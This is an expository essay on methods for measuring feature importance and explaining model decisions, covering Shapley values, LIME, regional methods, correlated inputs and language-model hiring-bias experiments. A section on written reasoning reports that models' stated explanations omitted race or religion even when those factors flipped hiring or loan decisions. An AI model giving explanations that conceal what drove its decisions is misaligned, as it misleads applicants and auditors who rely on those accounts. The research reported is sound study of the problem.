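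Even for a fixed model, the measured reliance on an input can depend on how correlated inputs are handled. The lender has to choose whether to scramble stated income across all applicants or only among those with the same payslip, which is similar to choosing how to fill in missing inputs for a Shapley value. The stated-income model's reliance on stated income is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second.

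Examining one fixed model also can't answer questions that depend on what other models could do. A model's heavy reliance on income doesn't show that income is needed to predict repayment, since another model might do as well with card spending. Finding out whether the lender could have avoided relying on race or a stand-in for it requires looking at the alternative models in the Rashomon set. If the set contains an equally accurate model that doesn't rely on race, the lender can't defend its own model's reliance on race as necessary for accuracy.

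The reply also doesn't help with models that don't exist yet. A general question about how much income counts in automated loan decisions covers more than one lender's current formula, and even that formula may change when the lender next retrains its model. The range of an input's importance across good models answers such questions better. Sometimes that range is narrow enough to be useful, as it was for coffee drinkers and their coupons.

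Finally, the person asking often has no access to the model. A defendant in Broward County can't rerun COMPAS with a different age or a shorter record. The company easily could, but outsiders have to infer the model's behaviour from its published scores. For race and sex, Fisher and colleagues could only narrow the model's reliance to a range from none to a 56% increase in error.

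## Tests on data where the relevant inputs are known

Outsiders can't check an estimate of how much COMPAS relies on race. Researchers who want to test methods for measuring importance avoid this problem by inventing the data. They write a function, compute its outputs on random inputs, and use each method to identify which inputs mattered. Since they wrote the function, they know which inputs it uses in each case and can check whether the results are correct.

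### A function that switches between inputs

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, test two popular methods on a function of six features, each drawn independently and evenly from the range −1 to 1:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

A lender's model would behave like this if it scored employees on salary and savings but self-employed applicants on turnover and years in business. Feature 5 never affects the output. The table below shows one case, with Shapley values computed against the average of all cases.

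| Feature | Value | Amount it adds under the formula in use | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | Selects the formula | 0.20 |
| Total | | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Feature 3 gets more credit than feature 1, even though the function does not use feature 3 in this case, because feature 3 comes before feature 6 in half of the orders that a Shapley value averages over. In those orders, the stand-in values for feature 6 are positive half the time, so adding feature 3 raises the average output by half of 0.8, or 0.4. In the other orders it adds nothing, so its credit is the average of 0.4 and 0, which is 0.2. By the same reasoning, a feature in use always gets three quarters of its value as credit, and an unused one gets a quarter. An unused feature therefore outranks one in use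 whenever its value is more than three times as far from zero as the other's.

Amoukou and Brunel prove a general version of this for functions that divide the possible inputs into boxes and apply a different linear formula in each box. The Shapley value of a feature in one case is a sum of terms from every box, including those the case is not in, so a feature can get credit even if the formula that applies to the case gives it a weight of zero. The theorem assumes independent inputs and exact computation, so correlation and sampling error can't explain this credit.

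They also say that such a feature can be globally irrelevant, but they mean only that it doesn't mark the edge of any box. Features 3 and 4 fit that description and still decide the output in half of all cases. A feature that has no weight in any box and marks no edges gets a Shapley value of zero under their own formula, as feature 5 does here.

One could defend the 0.2 because feature 3 counts in half of the baseline cases. If the stand-ins come only from cases where feature 6 is negative, the Shapley values become 0.2 for feature 1, 0.4 for feature 2 and zero for the rest, which is correct by Amoukou and Brunel's standard. But choosing the stand-ins this way requires knowing where the model switches, which is usually what the user is trying to find out.

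### LIME

The second method they test is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It approximates the model with a linear formula around one case. LIME generates artificial cases, runs the model on them, and fits the formula to the results so that the cases closest to the real one count most. The weights in the formula are the attributions.

For the switching function, some of the artificial cases fall on the other side of the switch, where features 3 and 4 affect the output. Amoukou and Brunel found that LIME gave weight to features that had no effect on the output in the cases they examined. They showed this by experiment and have not yet proved a theorem like the one for Shapley values.

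The user of LIME also has to decide how quickly an artificial case's weight falls with distance from the real one. Amoukou and Brunel trained a random forest on German credit data for 1,000 applicants with 20 features, then ran LIME with two widths for this weighting, one half the other. Many feature weights changed considerably, and 20% of them changed sign, so an applicant could be told that a feature raised her prediction under one setting and lowered it under the other.

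### Importance by region

Their remedy, R-LOCO, starts from a global measure. To measure the importance of feature 1, an analyst trains one model on all the features and another without feature 1, then records how much larger the second model's error is. The global measure averages this difference over all cases. R-LOCO keeps the differences for each case, giving each case a list of six numbers, one per feature. It then groups cases with similar lists and averages the lists within each group. A new case gets the average list of the group whose members have the most similar inputs.

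For the switching function, the averages of the squared differences are:

| Feature | Cases where feature 6 is negative | Cases where feature 6 is positive | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 each | 0 | 1/6 each |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 1/3 each | 1/6 each |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The global figure of 1/6 for feature 1 is correct as an average but wrong for both halves of the population. The regional figures require only one extra fact about the case, the sign of feature 6. Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a group contains only cases from one side of the switch, its figures for the other features depend only on the formula for that side. If the group also includes cases from the other side, the error grows in proportion to their share.

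The methods were run 50 times on each of three invented functions. The second function has the same design as the first but adds squares and square roots. The third multiplies pairs of features and has two features that act as switches. Each method ranked all the features except the switches, and its score was the share of the relevant features that it ranked at the top.

| Method | Switching function | With squares and roots | With products |
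|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true groups supplied | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, grouping cases by their inputs | 89% | 74% | 65% |
| Global leave-out measure | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |

Most of R-LOCO's errors come from putting cases in the wrong groups, since it was nearly perfect when the researchers supplied the correct groups. Grouping gets harder as the function gets more complicated.

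The 41% for Shapley values is suspiciously low, since picking two of the five features at random would score 40%. Under the exact formula, ranking the features by the size of their Shapley values should score about 80%, because a feature in use ranks below an ignored one only if its own value is fairly close to zero. R-LOCO's 97% would still be better, but by much less than the published gap. Someone should reproduce the 41% before anyone relies on it.

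Amoukou and Brunel also tested the methods on real data about diabetes and California house prices, where the true importance of each feature is unknown. They set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much a model's error rose. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the house prices, it did best for the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better after that. This test suits R-LOCO because R-LOCO also defines importance as a rise in error. Setting features to zero can also create unrealistic cases, as independent filling does.

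R-LOCO can also miss a switch in a feature's effect. Suppose the output is feature 2 when feature 1 is positive, and minus feature 2 when feature 1 is negative. Removing either feature increases the squared error by the same amount in both cases, so R-LOCO cannot separate the cases, even though feature 2 has opposite effects in them. Amoukou and Brunel show that recording the direction of each difference as well as its size solves this example.

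### Regions in which the methods agree

R-LOCO looks for cases with similar importance. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, instead look for regions where different measures of importance give the same answer. Their invented function is

$$f(x) = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4,$$

where features 2 and 3 are each either −1 or 1, and feature 4 tends to be higher when feature 3 is 1. A measure that ignores interactions gives feature 1 an effect of zero, because its effect is $3x_1$ when feature 2 is 1 and $-3x_1$ when it is −1. A measure that includes interactions gives it $3x_1x_2$. Among cases where feature 2 is 1, both measures give $3x_1$. The measures also disagree about feature 4 if one of them gives it credit for what it reveals about feature 3. That disagreement disappears among cases with the same value of feature 3.

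GRANITE finds such regions with a decision tree. At each step it tries many ways to split the cases in two and keeps the split that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen measures. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two measures differ only in how they treat interactions, any disagreement between them comes entirely from interactions. If those measures agree within a region, the model is close to additive there, and an analyst can state a feature's effect for the whole region without seeing a particular case.

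One test used hourly bicycle rentals in the Capital Bikeshare system in 2011 and 2012. In the trained model, whether a day is a working day matters only through interactions with other inputs. Its average effect over all other conditions is zero, but it changes the effect of the hour. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on days off. One measure of importance could therefore give working days a score of zero while another gives them a substantial score.

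After GRANITE split the data into regions by working day and time of day, the importance ranking of the other features also differed between regions. Outside the early morning, temperature mattered more than the year on days off and less on working days. In the early morning, no feature mattered much.

Using a few regions removed most of the disagreement. These are the shares of the disagreement that remained for the gradient boosting model, measured on cases that GRANITE had not used to choose the regions.

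| Measures compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves for individual cases and the average curve | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Importance with and without interactions | 42% | 16% | 6% |
| Scrambling a feature among similar cases and among all cases | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The results were similar for a neural network and a random forest. But bicycle rentals suit the method because working days and days off differ abruptly. Herbinger and colleagues say that when effects change smoothly, GRANITE may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

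*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) builds the regions into the model. An additive model has one curve for each feature, while a locally additive model can have several, with a simple condition on other features determining which one applies. For the bicycle data, the model has one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off. Each prediction is still a sum with one contribution per feature, so a reader who knows whether it is a working day can look up the contribution of 8 a.m.

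The new model loses little accuracy. On the bicycle data, it closed 83% of the gap in error between an ordinary additive model and one that also includes joint terms for pairs of features. Across 24 data sets, it never did worse than the additive model, and it matched or beat a model with pair terms on more than half. It needed about eight more curves than an additive model. In a study with 25 participants, people answered questions more accurately from its curves than from the heatmaps that display pair terms. A lender that can choose its model may do better to use this one than to explain a complicated model afterwards.

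### Finding the rule behind one prediction

Many decision rules use thresholds. For example, a rule might add points to a risk score if a defendant is under 25 and has more than three prior offences. *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026) studies data generated by a sum of such rules. A rule matters to a case if the case meets all the rule's conditions, so the inputs that should be identified as important differ from case to case.

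Vuk and colleagues' method, LocalLSSFind, examines the path a case takes through each tree of a random forest. It counts how often a group of features appears on these paths and whether each feature's value is high or low, for example low age together with a high number of prior offences. It keeps the groups that are common both on this case's paths and in the whole forest. They prove that with enough data the method finds exactly the rules that apply to the case. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent and that no feature appears in more than one rule.

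The researchers simulated data with 20 features and one or two rules, each combining two to four features. Groups of features from rules that applied to the case usually appeared on nearly all of its paths, and groups from other rules on almost none. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, failed to distinguish the rules that applied from those that didn't, even though the researchers made its task easier by not requiring it to get the direction right. But LocalLSSFind also had an advantage, because the data came from the kind of model it assumes.

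For rules with four features, the local method sometimes did worse than a ranking based on the whole forest, because few training cases follow the same long path as the case being explained. An analyst may therefore have enough data to describe the model in general but too little to explain one case.

Vuk and colleagues also applied the method to the 3,373 Broward County defendants whom Fisher and colleagues had studied. They trained a random forest to predict whether COMPAS gave a defendant a high score for violent recidivism. The forest predicted the same 84% chance of a high score for two defendants charged with felonies, a 35-year-old African-American woman with 13 prior offences and a 23-year-old white man with four. Her prediction seems to come mainly from her record, and his from the combination of his youth and his record. This explanation applies to the forest, which only imitates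 COMPAS, and it is plausible but unconfirmed because the relevant inputs for these two people aren't known.

### When irrelevant inputs rank highest

Researchers have also tested global measures this way, particularly with correlated inputs. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) generated 1,000 cases with five features. The outcome was the sum of features 1 and 2 plus random noise. They trained a random forest and recorded how much each feature's splits reduced the variance of the outcome, a standard measure of importance for forests. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of three patterns of correlation among the features.

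The two relevant features ranked highest when the inputs were uncorrelated, and also when every pair had a correlation of 0.8. When the relevant features had a correlation of only 0.5 with each other but 0.8 with the three irrelevant features, the irrelevant features ranked highest on average.

The correlations with the outcome, which follow from this set-up, suggest why:

| Correlations among the inputs | Correlation of each relevant feature with the outcome | Correlation of each irrelevant feature with the outcome |
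|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.8 for every pair | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 between features 1 and 2, 0.8 for other pairs | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In the third row, each irrelevant feature contains information about both relevant ones, so by itself it predicts the outcome better than either relevant feature does. A tree splits on one feature at a time, so it will often split on an irrelevant feature first. In a lender's model, card spending could rank above income and savings for this reason, even if it had no effect of its own on repayment.

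Fröhlich and colleagues propose reweighting the cases at every split so that the feature under consideration is no longer correlated with the others. This consistently improved the importance scores in their simulations. Stronger reweighting reduces the effective sample size, so the analyst has to give up some accuracy to get a better ranking.

Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, argue that the right measure for correlated inputs depends on its purpose. Someone deciding which data to collect can use a leave-out measure, which shows what an input adds to the others. Someone explaining a prediction may want to credit every input that carries the relevant information. For this purpose, Du et al. convert the inputs into uncorrelated ones, measure the importance of those, and pass the credit back to the original inputs.

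In the simplest case, with normally distributed inputs and a linear model with weights $\beta$, their method reproduces a formula that Genizi published in 1993. If $S$ is the square root of the correlation matrix, the credit for original feature $l$ is

$$v_l = \sum_j S_{jl}^2\, c_j^2, \qquad c_j = \sum_k S_{jk}\,\beta_k$$

Here $c_j^2$ is the importance of the uncorrelated feature $j$, and the credits add up to all the variation the inputs can predict. Suppose repayment depends only on income, and income has a 0.8 correlation with card spending. The formula gives 68% of the credit to income and 32% to spending. A leave-out measure gives income 36% and spending nothing, because spending carries most of the information in income and adds none of its own. Du and colleagues report that their method gave stable attributions in simulations with correlated inputs and in an analysis of HIV resistance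 to antibodies.

### What an answer key assumes

To mark answers as right or wrong, researchers have to choose a definition of importance first. Fröhlich and colleagues count a feature as relevant if it has a weight in the function that generated the outcome. That is a natural choice for a biologist looking for causes, but other definitions give different answers for the same data. These are the results for their third pattern of correlation:

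| Definition of importance | Features 1 and 2, each | Features 3, 4 and 5, each |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the function | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the outcome | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Share of predictable variation lost by leaving the feature out | 1.5% | 0% |
| Share of credit under Genizi's formula | 20.6% | 19.6% |

An analyst limited to one feature should choose an irrelevant one, meaning one that plays no part in producing the outcome, because it predicts best by itself. Dropping feature 1 while keeping the other four loses almost nothing. Genizi's formula gives the irrelevant features 59% of the credit in total. Each row is a correct calculation, but we can't use a simulation to determine which one a lender or an applicant ought to want.

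A test with a known answer can still refute a general claim. The switching function, though artificial, is enough to disprove the claim that Shapley values identify the features a model used in a given case. Success on an invented function is weaker evidence. R-LOCO did best on functions with clean regions, and LocalLSSFind did best on data made from threshold rules, as their designs would suggest. Amoukou and Brunel warn against extending their results much beyond piecewise linear models, partly because a true explanation is hard to define for other models.

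A model can also differ from the function that generated its training data. When Fröhlich and colleagues' random forest ranks an irrelevant feature highest, the forest may be using that feature for many of its splits. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the ranking would then be true to the model but not to the data.

Researchers can also find the correct answers for a trained model if they ask questions they can check by running it. Bilodeau and colleagues did this with their neural networks. They didn't have to invent a function, but they did need a complete case and a specific change.

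## Experiments on language models

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, takes a prompt of any length and content and predicts how the text should continue. Unlike a lender's form, which has the same boxes for every applicant, a prompt may state race as a label, suggest it only through a name or a college, or not indicate it at all. There is therefore no race column to shuffle across cases and no average prompt to use as a baseline. The complete case is the full text of the prompt, including the instructions on how to answer.

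Researchers therefore measure a factor's effect by editing. They write two versions of a prompt that differ only in the factor, run the model on both, and compare the outputs. For yes-or-no decisions on $n$ pairs of prompts, the average effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\left[M(x_s^{+}) - M(x_s^{-})\right] = \frac{n_{+} - n_{-}}{n}$$

Here $M$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $x_s^{+}$ and $x_s^{-}$ are the two versions of prompt $s$. Only $x_s^{+}$ gets a yes in $n_{+}$ of the pairs, and only $x_s^{-}$ does in $n_{-}$ of them. Each pair is a counterfactual about one case, but the average over pairs can hide changes in opposite directions, as it did for the matching rule.

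*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applies this method to fourteen models, which screened invented applicants for about 6,000 real American job postings. The two applicants in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and one distinctively white. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white-named applicant got a yes in 953 of 24,024 pairs, and only the Black-named applicant did in 443. The decision changed in 5.8% of the pairs, but the average effect was 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the decision changed in 15% of the pairs, and the average effect was 3.0 points in favour of Black names. Some of these changes may be due to the particular names rather than race.

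A prompt can also express the same factor in many ways. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose factors that might affect other models' decisions and write the edits to test them. For gender, some edits swapped the pronouns, some changed "Neil" to "Neila", and some added a phrase such as "male Director". When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 screened job candidates, the measured advantage for women ranged from 2.8 to 5.1 points depending on the edit.

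Removing a factor from a prompt is harder than adding it. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral resumes for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants of them. Each variant suggested one of four ethnicities and a gender only through details such as languages, hobbies and volunteering. The 18 models they tested could identify the group well, and they generally preferred resumes with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men. An employer that deletes the names from its resumes therefore still leaves signs of ethnicity in them.

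*PopResume* (2026) raises the further problem that inserting a demographic label by hand breaks its natural links with the rest of the resume. For instance, one of Arcuschin and colleagues' edits gave a loan applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. Such an edit can show the label's effect when everything else stays the same, but not how much of a gap between real groups of applicants arises through their schooling or work history.

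### Weights that a model can report

For some decisions, a language model can state its own priorities in general terms and be roughly right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, taught two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the preferences of 100 invented agents. Each agent made one kind of decision. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew five weights for each agent at random between −100 and 100, and the agent chose the option with the higher score:

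$$\text{score of option } o = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i\, o_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on attribute $i$, and $o_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable.

They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 examples in total. The examples showed the choices but never the weights. General knowledge didn't help the models infer the weights, since Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

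To find out which weights a model had learned, Plunkett and colleagues had it make 50 new choices for each agent and estimated the weights from those choices. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the researchers prompted the model to consider a choice on the agent's behalf but to output only how heavily it weighted each attribute. They averaged ten answers per agent. These conversations didn't include the model's earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them.

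The models' reports were far from exact, but they were much better than guesses. These are the correlations between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the choices:

| Preferences | Who reports the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instilled at random | The original model, before any fine-tuning | .10 | −.01 |
| Instilled at random | The model that learned the preferences | .54 | .50 |
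| Instilled at random | The same model after training in reporting | .74 | .75 |
| The model's own | The model before training in reporting | .46 | .40 |
| The model's own | The model after training in reporting | .71 | .70 |

To train the models to report their weights, the researchers showed each model the correct weights for half of the agents and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The last two rows cover 100 new agents whose preferences the models had not been taught. For example, when GPT-4o chose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean, it had only its existing associations about what he might like. Training on the first set of agents still made its reports about the new ones more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues note that the best correlation found in people reporting their own weights is about .80.

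A model can reach a correlation of this size without knowing much about how large the weights are. Suppose the true weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, and a model answers only "100" or "−100". If it gets the sign right 81% of the time, its reports will correlate with the true weights at .54, and if it gets the sign right 93% of the time, at .74. However, 50 choices give only a noisy estimate of five weights, and this noise lowers the correlations. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspect at all, because fine-tuning on the choices might have made them tend to give matching reports as a side effect.

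The experiment is also limited because it treats preferences as additive. The instilled preferences are additive by design, so a correct general answer has to exist for them. The researchers estimated the actual weights using a regression with one term for each attribute and none for combinations. This suits the instilled preferences, but nobody knows whether the models' own preferences are additive. GPT-4o might, for example, count sugar against a cereal only when the cereal is also expensive. The regression would then give the average effect of sugar across the pairs of cereals it included, and a report could match that average while being wrong about many individual choices. The rise from .46 to .71 shows that GPT-4o can learn to report the additive part of its preferences, but it doesn't show whether interactions between attributes are small.

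### The same names in a fuller prompt

Answers are less stable in hiring experiments, where the researchers don't write the decision rule. Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed racial and gender gaps from models' decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether this held when the prompt looked more like a real employer's.

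They took just over a hundred real resumes from information technology and gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white, male or female candidate. The model had to answer yes or no to an interview. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fairness. The realistic version added that the job was at Meta, where it was located, and a long description of the company's culture from its careers page. These are the gaps in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions, with positive numbers where Black candidates did better:

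| Model | Simple prompt | Prompt with Meta's details |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

Women also did better than men with the longer prompt, generally by smaller margins. An auditor who used only the simple prompt would have reported that race hardly affects these models' outputs, but with only the longer prompt the same auditor would have reported a substantial effect for most of them.

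Part of the growth comes from lower acceptance rates. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates under the simple prompt but only 40% with Meta's details. When a model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are close enough to rejection for a name to change the decision, just as extra income couldn't help an applicant who had already passed. But if a Black name had multiplied the odds of an interview by the same factor under both prompts, the gap would have grown only from 1.9 points to about 4 for Mistral Small, and from 1.1 to about 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both gaps grew more than this, so the effect of the name itself seems to have changed with the text around it.

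The gap also changed with the anti-bias instruction. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small was 4.1 points with a stern warning against discrimination in either direction and 14.9 with an instruction to double-check for hidden assumptions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was larger with the warning (10.8 points) than with the instruction to double-check (5.4). So an employer would need to know which model it was using to choose the better instruction.

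The format of the answer also affected the racial gap. Karvonen and Marks asked some models for a chain of thought, which is a short written reasoning before the answer. They report that this removed the gap, and that it came back when they told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Their raw figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this pattern. The gap was 8.4 points without reasoning, almost zero with it, and about 7 when they added the top 10% instruction. The figures for GPT-4o fit less well. Its gaps under the same three conditions were 6.6, 3.8 and 4.6 points, so reasoning only shrank the gap and the added instruction changed it little.

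Karvonen and Marks could not find which part of the text caused the gaps. They suspected the passages about diversity in Meta's description, but the gaps stayed about the same size after they deleted them. Descriptions of General Motors and of Palantir, a software company, also produced gaps. The size of the gaps varied, but every clear gap favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

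#### What the written reasoning left out

A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether race affected a particular decision. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 resumes for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the name and pronouns changed. None of the explanations mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the candidate's whole career had been in military and government IT. The model recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams", citing transferable skills, and rejecting "Todd Baker", citing a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

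Arcuschin and colleagues found the same thing in loan decisions. Adding a sentence about religious affiliation led Claude Sonnet 4 to describe the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one application and an acceptable one in another. Applicants from minority religions were approved 3.7 percentage points more often, but the explanations cited religion in only 12% of cases where the decision changed. Tan and colleagues report that asking for reasons could even amplify the bias in their tests with Singaporean resumes.

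These results are compatible with those of Plunkett and colleagues, who asked models directly for the weights on five listed attributes. In the hiring and loan experiments, the models had to choose which factors to mention, and they left out one that had changed the answer.

#### A common cause inside the model

Although the effect of race varied so much, Karvonen and Marks were able to reduce it in the same way everywhere. As a language model reads a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference as a direction $u$ that represents race. They then moved every activation $v$ to a neutral midpoint $b$ along that direction:

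$$v' = v - \left(\langle v, u \rangle - b\right)u$$

The term $\langle v, u \rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along $u$. The researchers did the same for gender. They derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, yet the edit cut the gaps in all the hiring prompts they tried, usually to under 1 point and always to under 2.5. They could do this only for the four open models in the table (the Gemma models and Mistral Small), because the edit requires access to a model's internals.

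The edit also worked when the resumes gave no names. Before the edit, Mistral Small's interview rate was 4.5 to 13.1 points higher for members of the alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, than for members of Georgetown's or Emory's. Afterward, the gap was at most 3 points under every instruction. This suggests that a model can represent race in much the same way across prompts, even though the representation's effect on the decision depends on the prompt. A general statement about whether the model detects race may therefore be sound even when one about how race affects its decisions isn't.

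### Other models, tasks and job advertisements

In 2026, Arcuschin and colleagues repeated parts of this work, testing seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the resumes that Karvonen and Marks had used. They found effects of 3 to 5 points, again in favour of women and of candidates with Black-sounding names. They think the effects are smaller because their models wrote out their reasoning first. Their procedure also discards any factor that a model often cites as a reason, and they tested only one job description, for a software engineer.

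They ran the same search on loan applications and university admissions. Every gender effect they detected favoured women, and every race or ethnicity effect favoured the minority group. The effects of other factors depended on the task. Writing in a formal tone raised loan approval rates by 3.3 and 4.4 points in two Gemma models, but they did not detect tone as a hidden factor in hiring or admissions. Speaking Spanish raised the interview rate by 4 points in one model, QwQ-32B, for a job whose description didn't mention languages. The language of the prompt seemed to matter too. When they adapted an earlier study of GPT-3.5-turbo, they found six significant biases in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian, though failing to detect a bias doesn't prove there is none.

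The effect of an applicant's name can change direction depending on which model does the screening. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same instructions and the same applicants. Only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap, including GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a shift between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the older generation.

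Gao and colleagues' gaps are also smaller than those Karvonen and Marks found with Meta's details. Their prompt includes the employer's name but no description of its culture and no anti-bias instruction. They used the same prompt throughout, so their study can't show whether the difference comes from the prompt, the resumes or the models.

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the context by writing 20 pairs of job advertisements. In each pair, one advertisement used inclusive language, such as a welcome to candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, and the other had the same job title but called for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style. Six small models, acting as recruiters, rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend the job to candidates who were identical except for a label giving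 their race.

| Candidate's label | Inclusive advertisement | Cultural-fit advertisement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black or African American | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic American | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

With the inclusive advertisement, changing the label from white to Black raises the average rating by 1.29 points. With the cultural-fit advertisement, the same change raises it by only 0.09. Subtracting the first effect from the second gives −1.20. This is the same test for an interaction that gave 50 for the lender's product score. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe the cultural-fit wording as a penalty on non-white candidates. But white candidates had the lowest average under both advertisements, so in these ratings the wording mostly removed an advantage that non-white candidates had.

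The effect reversed when the models played a job seeker and rated their interest in the job. A Black persona rated the inclusive advertisement 0.37 points higher than a white persona did, and the cultural-fit advertisement 0.54 points lower. Without a racial label, interest was 0.73 points lower for the cultural-fit advertisement than for the inclusive one. That drop was close to the 0.68 for the white persona and less than half the 1.60 for the Black persona.

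Gender showed a similar but weaker pattern. The recruiter models rated women 0.13 points below men when advertisements were full of words such as "competitive", and 0.42 points above men when they were full of words such as "collaborative". Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested the change for each gender separately and found it significant only for women, which is weaker evidence of an interaction than testing whether the two changes differed would be. In this part of the study, the two kinds of advertisement were also for different jobs, such as regional director and patient care coordinator. The pattern remained when the models received only the job descriptions, but disappeared when they received only the titles.

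The models were far smaller than the leading ones, so the exact numbers may not carry over to them. But together with the experiments on Meta's details, the results make it hard to defend a single figure for the effect of race or gender on a model's hiring decisions. Even the direction of the effect is only a general tendency. Most of the recent models in these studies favoured Black candidates and women when they favoured anyone, while Tan and colleagues' models leaned toward Chinese and Caucasian men.

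### Graphs of a single prompt

Editing a prompt can show that a factor's effect depends on the context, but not how the model combines the factor with the context. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic for tracing the steps between a prompt and the next word, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of internal features joined by weighted arrows. An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside the model, often with a recognizable meaning such as "Texas", whereas an input feature is something like the applicant's income.

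To build a graph, the researchers first train a substitute for part of the model. It does roughly the same work using a large stock of internal features, only a few of which are active at once. They then run the original model on one prompt and record its attention, meaning how much each word draws on each earlier word. They hold the attention fixed at the recorded values, along with some scaling factors, and add correction terms so that the substitute gives exactly the original output. What reaches each feature is now a simple sum of contributions. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

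$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is on this prompt and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them. Finally, they remove the features and arrows that contribute little to the output.

In one example, Lindsey and colleagues prompted the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To check the graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

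The graph is in effect an additive model of a single case. Another prompt would activate other features and shift the attention, changing both $a_s$ and $w_{s \to t}$, so it needs its own graph. Even with a separate graph for each prompt, Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Ameisen and colleagues also looked for circuits that hold for all prompts. Some connections between features run directly through the model's weights without passing through attention, and their strength is the same for every prompt. But a model has millions of features, and nearly every pair has some connection of this kind, including pairs that are never active together. They call these meaningless connections interference, and reduced it by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together in a sample of text. The result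 then depends on the sample, much as the importance of payment history depended on who applied for loans. Ameisen and colleagues list the difficulty of understanding such global circuits among the limitations of their work.

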